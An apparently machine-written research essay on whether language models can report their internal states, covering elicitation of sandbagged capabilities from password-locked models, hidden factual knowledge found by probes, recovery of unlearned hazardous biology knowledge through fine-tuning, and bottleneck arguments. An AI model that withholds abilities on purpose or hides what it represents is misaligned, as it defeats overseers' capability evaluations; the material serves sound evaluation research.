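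Experiments on models with hidden abilities show that the order in the table is not strict. A password-locked model withholds an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so researchers know the ability is there. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested several conditions on a password-locked model built from Mistral. Five examples in the prompt brought its accuracy to 57.8%, while two kinds of fine-tuning reached only 39.2% and 28.2%. A second model had gone through circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity an ability relies on. With that model, five examples reached 26.8%, fine-tuning reached 55.2% and 58.4%, and writing the first words of the answer for the model reached 60.8%.

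Researchers who tried only examples would have underestimated the second model, and those who went straight to fine-tuning would have underestimated the first. Before they conclude from a failed attempt that a model can't report something, researchers should check that the same method gets a report from a model known to be withholding something similar.

Researchers can also change activations directly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such method recovered as much capability as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. The method does not change the weights, so training cannot explain its success, but the altered activations may themselves supply information.

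### Answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues found in *Inside-Out* (2025) that a model may not produce an answer its activations favour, even in a thousand attempts. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions each, about who wrote a book, a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. For each question, they collected one answer generated by always choosing the most likely next token and 1,000 randomly sampled answers. Another language model marked the answers as correct or incorrect. They added the reference answer when it was missing from the samples, which happened for 64% of questions.

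They then gave every answer a score S and calculated

K = (pairs in which S ranks the correct answer higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

They measured expressed knowledge with three scores based on the model's output probabilities. Two reflect how likely the model is to produce the answer. The third is the probability that the model, when shown the answer, calls it correct. They measured internal knowledge with a linear probe applied to the model's activations on the question and answer together.

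One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma's probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its own judgements of the answers ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. Yet Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples.

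The probe had a higher K than the best output-based score for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. This share fell to 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that the model had produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

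A thousand failures on a single question leave an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance of a correct answer, by the calculation used for the brackets. That is close to an inability to produce the answer by sampling, but other ways of eliciting it might still work. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording for each question and did not let the models reason in writing. Among the output-based scores, asking the models to judge a proposed answer always revealed the most, which is why Llama's gap is so small. A model can therefore recognise some answers that it seems unable to produce. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge also requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but they tested only three.

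### What the probe contributes

The information the probe uses to identify the maker of the B58, an obscure bus, must come from the model rather than from the probe's own training. Gekhman and colleagues removed any question from the training set that also appeared in the test set, so the probe, a linear classifier, could not have learned the answer there. Halving the training set to 1,000 questions also hardly changed the probe's performance.

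A probe can still succeed by a shortcut. If the right answers in its training set come from questions the model knows and the wrong answers from questions it doesn't, the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. To avoid this risk, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one that the same model gave at a high temperature. They did not test whether a probe trained another way would have learned the shortcut.

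The correct answers in the training set were also the ones the model was likely to give, so the probe could have learned to prefer likely answers. But such a probe would have ranked the never-sampled answers near the bottom, so this shortcut cannot explain the 9%.

The experimenters supplied the candidate answer and trained the probe to find whatever separates right answers from wrong ones. The model would have to do both alone. The result shows that the activations distinguish the right answer once someone has suggested it. It does not show that the model could retrieve the answer unaided, or that any later layer uses the direction the probe found. Researchers could test whether later layers use it by patching along that direction and checking whether the model's own judgement of "Volvo Buses" changed.

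### When fine-tuning brings an answer back

The first five conditions in the table leave the model's weights unchanged. If a model names an obscure bus manufacturer under any of them, and the prompt did not reveal the answer, the model either guessed or already had the information. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so researchers need to show that the training did not teach the answer before they treat a success as evidence about the original model.

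Researchers can separate inability to report from failure to elicit a report by limiting what the eliciting training changes. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes small networks that report which attributes an input has and are then trained to stop reporting one of them. Suppose such a network computes a signal that is 4 when the attribute is present and 0 when it is absent, adds a constant of −1, and reports the attribute if the total is positive. Changing the constant to −10 ends the reports but leaves the signal intact. In the real networks, adjusting only that constant could bring the reports back. Adjusting one number can't create a detector for the attribute, so the network must already have had one.

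When training can change the whole network, researchers can instead train it on some facts and test it on unrelated ones. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this approach in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to study unlearning, which is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. They count knowledge as removed only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the answer to a question. This means a different answer would not have changed the weights in any predictable way.

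Researchers made a model unlearn facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened barely helps in dating another, so improvement on the untrained facts suggests that the unlearning had only suppressed them. When the facts came from the model's original training, its accuracy on the untrained ones reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, as long as they had done little damage to the model's other abilities.

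That ratio includes correct guesses, so it somewhat overstates what survived. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that score would be 53%, which is about four-fifths as far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Deeb and Roger also checked that training on some facts does not teach the others. They invented people with random birth years and trained a model on only some of them. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When they first taught a model all the birth years and then made it unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods left it with less than 35% of the original model's accuracy even after retraining. Those methods may have removed the information or hidden it in a way that this retraining could not undo. Deeb and Roger point out that their test might fail if a method hid each fact in a different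 part of the network. Recovering the facts is therefore much stronger evidence that the information remained than failing to recover them is that it was removed.

Later studies have extended the test. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained models on paragraphs about a concept, leaving out direct answers to the test questions, and found that accuracy had levelled off by the second pass through the text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a natural comparison with a model trained from scratch without the facts and then given the same fine-tuning.

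Recovery can even follow training on unrelated material. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied an unlearning method called RMU to Qwen3.5, which lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science data, and the score rose to 78.3%. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that unrelated fine-tuning moved the weights almost straight back along the path the erasure had taken, which suggests how such recovery can happen.

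Whether training restores a missing fact can depend on whether the training text includes it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), training on a secret restored it within three steps, wherever in the network the researchers had edited it out. Fifty steps of training on background text that never mentioned the secret did not restore it at all. The quick recovery does not show that the secret was still there, because the model could have learned it again from the training text.

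The bracket count needs another control. If researchers train the model to count brackets in some texts, it will also get better at counting them in others, so testing it on new texts doesn't show whether it learned to count or learned to report a count it already had. (Deeb and Roger make the same point about capabilities such as coding.) The researchers could instead train two copies on the same examples, with the tracker disabled in one throughout. If the intact copy can state the number after 50 examples and the other needs 2,000, the intact copy's reports probably draw on the tracker's count, though training might have created the connection between that count and the answer. A better test of whether the model could already access the count would be to train it to report something else, such as the number of open quotation marks, and then ask it about brackets.

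### Knowledge confined to a removable part

If deleting part of a network really removes some knowledge, restoring that knowledge should take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Researchers can check this in networks trained to keep certain knowledge in one place. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to train such networks by controlling which parts each piece of training data can change.

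Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. Training on biology articles could change only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. After training, the researchers set those parts to zero, then measured how much biology text each of several models needed to predict such text as well as a model trained normally on all the articles.

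| How the model came to lack biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | 13 million |
| Training without biology articles | 85 million |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science | 92 million |
| Confining biology to one part and deleting it | 92 million |

The unlearned model had a large head start, so it must have kept much of what it seemed to have lost. The model with the deleted part had no head start, which is good evidence that the deletion removed nearly everything it had learned from the biology articles. If that model answered a biology question correctly after fine-tuning, the answer would mostly reflect new learning. Shilov and colleagues note that their models are far smaller than current ones and that they measured how well the models predict text, not how well they answer questions.

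*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tests a related method, GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small removable module to every layer for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. In the main comparison, which used models with 800 million parameters, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a subject it was supposed to lack. This reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method, but GRAM models with the module removed resisted the fine-tuning about as well as models trained without the subject. The researchers expect that more fine-tuning would partly restore the subject even in the GRAM models. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

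Jin and colleagues moved knowledge into a removable part after the original training. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks called experts. They added new experts to Qwen3.5, trained it so that hazardous biology knowledge collected in them, then cut them out and applied a light round of unlearning to what remained. The cut model scored 32.4% on the biology test. After the same ordinary fine-tuning that had restored the RMU model, the score rose only to 42.8%. But they reattached the new experts during that fine-tuning, so that new biological knowledge would collect in them, and cut them out again afterwards. The result shows that a developer can keep training such a model safely, but not how quickly someone with only the cut model could restore the removed knowledge.

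Their experiment is also evidence against inferring missing access from separate subsystems. Removing the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's score by 48.4 points on hazardous biology but by only 2.9 points on a broad test of academic knowledge, so the biology knowledge was separate enough to remove almost cleanly. With the experts attached, the model answered 80.8% of the biology questions correctly, so it could use that knowledge to answer.

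## Moving from facts about parts to claims about the whole model

Probes, ablations and patches give facts about parts of a model, such as the biology experts in Qwen3.5. Questions about what a model knows, or whether it can explain an answer, concern the whole model. Something true of every part can be false of the whole. At least one argument from a part to the whole is valid, but its premises are hard to establish.

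### The bottleneck argument

Suppose that the bracket tracker can influence the model's report only through one channel, such as a single vector. The report then can't carry more information about the tracker's state than the channel does. Let X be the bracket depth in the tracker (the number of open brackets), C the state of the channel, and R the report. Since X affects R only through C, someone who knows C learns nothing more about X from R, so I(X; R | C) = 0. We can write the information that C and R together give about X in two ways:

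I(X; C) + I(X; R | C) = I(X; R) + I(X; C | R).

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative. So

I(X; R) ≤ I(X; C).

This is the data-processing inequality applied to a report. Fano's inequality turns it into a limit on accuracy. If X has M possible values and the report is wrong with probability P_e, then

H(X | R) ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log₂(M − 1),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H(X | R) is our remaining uncertainty about the depth after we hear the report. To remove it, someone could tell us whether the report was right, which takes at most h(P_e) bits on average, and if it was wrong, which of the other M − 1 values was correct. Since h(P_e) is never more than 1 bit, a simpler bound follows:

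P_e ≥ (H(X | R) − 1) / log₂ M.

Now suppose that 16 depths are equally likely, so X has an entropy of 4 bits, and that the channel carries 1 bit about it. At least 3 bits of uncertainty remain after the report, so P_e is at least (3 − 1)/4, or one half. However the rest of the model works, its report can be right at most 50% of the time. (Fano's full inequality gives 48.8%.)

A channel can carry 1 bit by having many states and passing on the right depth about half the time. If it has only two states, the report can be right at most 2 times in 16, because each state can lead to only one best guess. But those two states could still let the model say reliably whether the depth is above 8. A limit on reporting the exact depth is therefore not evidence that the model can report nothing about it.

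### Finding a narrow enough channel

Transformers do contain a bottleneck of this kind, but its limit is far too high to matter. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the next-token prediction depends only on the vector for the last token at the last layer, so everything relevant to the prediction has to reach that vector. If the vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it can hold 65,536 bits, and a bracket depth needs only 4.

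To get a useful limit, a researcher has to show that the channel carries little information about X, and a probe's failure can't show this. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses the fact that a probe's expected penalty is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains about a property once we know the activations. If a probe averages a penalty of 3 bits on the 16 depths, the activations carry at least 1 bit about the depth, but they may carry all 4 bits in a form that the probe can't read.

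One solution is to use a channel with few possible states. If the model can answer only "yes" or "no", its answer carries at most 1 bit, and a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits. Another is to patch each of the 16 depths into the tracker in turn and compare the vectors that reach the channel. If the vectors are identical, the channel carries no information from the tracker on that text. Small differences are harder to interpret, because a powerful enough reader could recover the depth from them even if the question-answering subsystem could not.

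### What breaks the argument

The argument fails if the researcher has missed a route. If the report can also draw on a second channel S, the limit rises to

I(X; C, S) = I(X; C) + I(X; S | C).

Measuring S separately isn't enough to calculate this. S may carry no information about X alone but a lot in combination with C.

The model may also recompute X from the prompt. Suppose the tracker and a separate recount are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on at least 90% of texts, so the report will seem to be based on the tracker's state even if no information passes from the tracker to the report. Experimenters can remove this correlation by setting the tracker's depth at random, regardless of the text. A recount then provides no information about the tracker's state, and the bottleneck argument applies again.

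Written reasoning lets the model use the channel more than once. Suppose the channel carries 1 bit in each forward pass and the depth is 11. Over four passes, the model could write that the depth is above 8, not above 12, above 10 and not above 11, which leaves only 11. This works only if the channel can carry the answer to a different question each time, because repeating the same bit adds no information.

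Later passes can also use attention to read activations stored at earlier positions, so a researcher who counts only the bits in the written words will underestimate how much information is available to those passes.

A model that can run code might report the right depth by counting the brackets with a script, but this is just another recount. A tool that showed the model its own activations would instead open a new route from the tracker to the report.

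### A bit split between two parts

A model can represent X even if researchers probe each of its parts separately and never find X. For example, let y be 1 if a text has an unclosed bracket and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be a random bit, like a coin flip. If one part of the model holds r and another holds r XOR y, then y can be computed from the two parts together but not from either alone.

| y | First part: r | Second part: r XOR y |
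|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever y is, each part holds a 1 half the time, so even a reader with unlimited computing power can learn nothing about y from one part alone. A reader with both parts can compute r XOR (r XOR y) = y. This differs from the earlier XOR example, where a reader with one hidden layer could recover the information but a linear reader could not.

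Patching can find what these probes miss. If an experimenter flips the bit in either part, any component that combines the two will get the wrong value of y. If no component combines them, the activations still contain y, but the model can't use it. One could then reasonably deny that the model represents y in any sense that matters for its behaviour.

In a real network, r is unlikely to be a coin flip, but it could be any feature of the text that is unrelated to y. Herrmann and Levinstein mention a model that stores truth values along one direction but reverses the sign depending on the subject. Suppose true sentences about cities and false sentences about numbers both have positive values. If both kinds are equally common, a probe that reads this direction without information about the subject can't tell whether a sentence is true.

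Some evidence supports a milder version of this. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein had also tested other researchers' probes, which identified true statements with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

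Common methods can easily miss information that is split across layers. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), they often assume that a concept sits in a single layer and does not depend on interactions between layers. Researchers can instead give a probe two representations joined together, which *Conditional probing* (2021) allows in its definition of a probe. But a model with 64 layers has 2,016 pairs of layers, and a bit could be split across three layers so that no pair reveals it. A failed search is therefore evidence only about the parts and combinations that researchers tested.

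### What it takes for a part to represent something

Considering all the parts together creates the opposite problem. The vectors that enter the first layer contain the whole text, so they carry full information about the number of brackets, the number of vowels and anything else the text determines. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if mental representation is just carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But that standard is so easy to meet that we learn little about what a model knows by applying it.

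Harding suggests that activations represent a property if they meet three criteria. They must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT, an older language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher who says that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb is claiming that the model misrepresented a noun.

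To test whether a system uses the information, Harding proposes removing it from the activations while leaving everything else unchanged. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode it. The intervention should therefore make every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where h is the activation vector, a is the intervention, and g is any such probe. If the system then does worse at the task, it was using the information. In practice, it is hard to leave everything else unchanged. For "The man with the children [blank] at us", an intervention that erases whether each noun is singular might also damage the parse that shows which noun the verb goes with.

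*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the concept less general and so less useful in explanations. But this tie is helpful for questions about access, because a model may use information for one task but not for another.

The same paper also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding included it because researchers want to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Researchers who drop it from the definition should still keep the test, because a patch that makes a model report a false depth is some of the best evidence that its reports depend on the patched state.

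Harding limits this account to "subpersonal" representations, which belong to a system's components. A layer could therefore meet all three criteria without the model knowing the depth the way a person might.

### The mereological fallacy and the Chinese room

Some philosophers think it is a mistake even to describe parts in psychological terms. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker argued that neuroscientists commit a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes) when they ascribe to the brain attributes, such as thinking and remembering, that belong only to the whole animal. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes their charge that neuroscientists rejected Descartes's separate mind but then gave its role to the brain.

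This view draws on Wittgenstein, who argued that psychological attributes are conceptually connected to behaviour, as *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024) explains. Someone who wants an apple may reach for it, but neither a brain nor layer 40 of a language model can reach for anything. By this standard, the claim "the early layers believe that the passage is in Spanish" is meaningless rather than false.

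In 1969, Daniel Dennett drew a related distinction between the personal level, where we explain what people do by their beliefs, desires and pains, and the subpersonal level, where we explain it by the workings of their parts. He agreed with Bennett and Hacker that we should not confuse the two, but argued in reply to them that some brain processes are similar enough to guessing or deciding that it makes sense to stretch those words to cover them.

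That is a good reply to the charge of meaninglessness, but a word used in an extended sense doesn't support every conclusion that its ordinary sense does. If "the tracker knows the depth" means only that its activity varies with the depth and affects later layers, it does not follow that the model can tell us the depth. Critics of Dennett's distinction can also point out that the two levels can't be completely separate, because when a patch to one activation changes a model's answer, a fact about a part explains something the whole model did.

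In his Chinese room argument of 1980, John Searle inferred what a whole system lacks from what one part of it lacks. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a book. To people outside, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Because the man understands none of it, Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

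According to the "systems reply", the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that when he says in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, he is reporting on only one of them.

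Philosophers still disagree about whether the room understands Chinese, but it is easier to tell what information the man and the room can each report. Suppose the room has received a story in Chinese. The man can't name the hero when asked in English, but the room produces the name when asked in Chinese. Showing that one subsystem can't use the bracket count is like testing the man, because the whole model may still be able to report the count.

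### Standards for a model's beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein set a standard for the whole model, asking what an internal representation would have to be like for us to say that the model has beliefs. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs don't work. Economists can pay people according to how accurate their forecasts are, but a language model can't receive the money. The standard has four requirements, all of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

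- Accuracy: the beliefs that researchers decode are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are consistent, so that "Paris is in France and Proust was French" gets the same verdict if its two halves change places.
- Uniformity: the same decoding method works for different subjects.
- Use: the model uses the representation to decide what to output, in the way that beliefs guide action.

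Accuracy and coherence together are not enough, because a representation of "true and easy to verify" could pass both tests on most sets of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a thought experiment in which a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. An experimenter then shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation seems to work like a belief.

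This test resembles Stich's idea of free inference, since the model has to combine the belief with a goal. The test is hard to apply in general because researchers need to know something about what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would act on them differently.

One objection to the uniformity requirement is that a representation could become uniform because someone invented a better decoding method, even though the model had not changed. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. They want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the right answer, which is possible only if a method that works on subjects where we do know the answers also works on new ones.

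They also accept that a model might track the truth piecemeal, with no single representation of it. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, so it could fail their standard and still, in that sense, know whether a sentence is true.

### Choosing the whole

"The whole model" can mean a language model, which gives probabilities for the next token, or the system that uses it. That system may add only a rule for choosing tokens, or it may include tools and several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw this distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* and point out that mechanistic interpretability explains the model, whereas capability tests usually measure the system.

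A correct report of the bracket depth supports a different conclusion for each of these wholes:

| Whole | What it includes | What a correct report shows |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The weights, the text and stored activations | The depth can reach the output without further writing |
| Model with written reasoning | Its own written steps as well | The model can reach the depth over several passes |
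| Agent with tools | Programs and files as well | The agent can find the depth, perhaps with a script |
| Assistant character | The role that training gives the model in conversation | The character states the depth when someone asks |

Evidence about a model may not apply to a larger system that contains it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that a feature inside a model may only point to a process elsewhere in the system. For example, an agent might keep its bracket count in a file, while the model's activations represent only the file's name. A researcher who finds no count in the activations could be right about the model but wrong about the agent, which can open the file and report the number.

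Evidence about a larger whole may not apply to a smaller one either. If the agent reports the depth after opening the file, this doesn't show that the model could have reported it in one forward pass. So a claim that "the model can't say X" should name the whole that the researchers tested.

### The Assistant's point of view

The Assistant is a character that the model is trained to respond as, not an additional component of the network. Developers first train a base model to predict text of all kinds, then teach it to respond as this character in a later stage called post-training. Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its base model and found that the base model already had a J-space that took part in its processing. Post-training seems to add the Assistant's point of view.

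In one test, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading that sentence, the lens readout included "unsafe" and "dangerous". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it included "safe". In the base model, words such as "pain" and "feels" appeared for both doses. Across nine prompts in which a user mentioned a recent death, both models expressed sympathy in their replies, but words like "sorry" and "grief" were more prominent in the post-trained model's readout before its reply began.

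The post-trained model also showed signs of monitoring itself. Gurnee and colleagues told both models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. Both models usually failed, in that the forbidden concept appeared in the readouts. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%, respectively. They call the self-monitoring interpretation tentative, because the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure.

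Dehaene and Naccache describe the base model as having a workspace but apparently no self-monitoring, and call this one of the paper's most arresting results. It is also a reason to distinguish "the model" from "the Assistant". A base model can continue text as many different speakers, so it may answer "What are you thinking?" as whichever speaker seems likely to come next.

The distinction between what a model represents and what it reports remains useful after post-training. When Gurnee and colleagues told the post-trained model to play characters such as a demon or a poet, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the lens at the start of its reply. Neither word ranked highly when the prompt identified the model as Claude. If the model then claimed, in character, to be a demon, the self-report would be false, but it would be poor evidence that the model had no information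 that the role was fictional.

A model can also leave information unspoken when it isn't playing another character. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option the model had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens readouts, much more than in the base model's. Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected.

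By contrast, when the researchers made the model start with a factual error or a choice that clearly didn't fit someone else's preferences, it defended the mistake in only 3% of cases. The model seems to have represented an objection without voicing it. But nobody asked whether it objected, so the result does not show that it was unable to report the objection.

### Separate neurons and unreportable reasoning

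A study like that of Han and colleagues might suggest that language and reasoning use distinct neurons, but this is not enough to establish that a model cannot report its reasoning. That conclusion could still be true of some models and some kinds of reasoning.

If "its reasoning" includes the result, the study's findings count against the conclusion. Han and colleagues framed every task as next-token prediction, so the models had to put the results of their reasoning into words. When the researchers disabled physical reasoning neurons, the models still wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. The models could mostly still reason when language neurons were disabled, but they made grammatical mistakes. Activity in the reasoning neurons therefore affects what a model says.

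The conclusion is more plausible if it concerns intermediate steps, or the method behind them. To support it, researchers would still need several kinds of evidence:

1. A precise claim. Being unable to state an intermediate sum is different from being unable to explain how one adds.
2. Broader evidence of separation, covering attention heads and shared directions as well as MLP neurons.
3. A test of transmission. Experimenters could patch an intermediate result in the reasoning neurons and see whether later processing, including activity in the language neurons, changes to match.
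4. Evidence that every report must pass through the language neurons. The models could still give mostly sound answers with many of these neurons disabled, which suggests that the content of an answer may have other routes.
5. A limit on what those neurons can receive. If they are the only route, researchers must still show that too little information about the reasoning gets through.
6. A test of report, in which experimenters change an intermediate result but not the text.
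7. Serious attempts at elicitation, beyond one wording and an immediate answer.
8. A clear choice of whole. If the model reasons partly in writing, some of its intermediate steps are already in the text, though the text may omit or misdescribe what happens inside the network.

Other experiments suggest a mixed answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added two numbers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 often used unstated intermediate steps that were represented along the same kind of directions as its reports.

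A direct test could use a problem such as (4 + 17) × 2. An experimenter could change the model's internal value for the sum from 21 to 23, then ask the model what it got before doubling. If it answered 23 and controls ruled out other explanations, it would have reported a step in its reasoning, even if its language and reasoning neurons overlapped very little.
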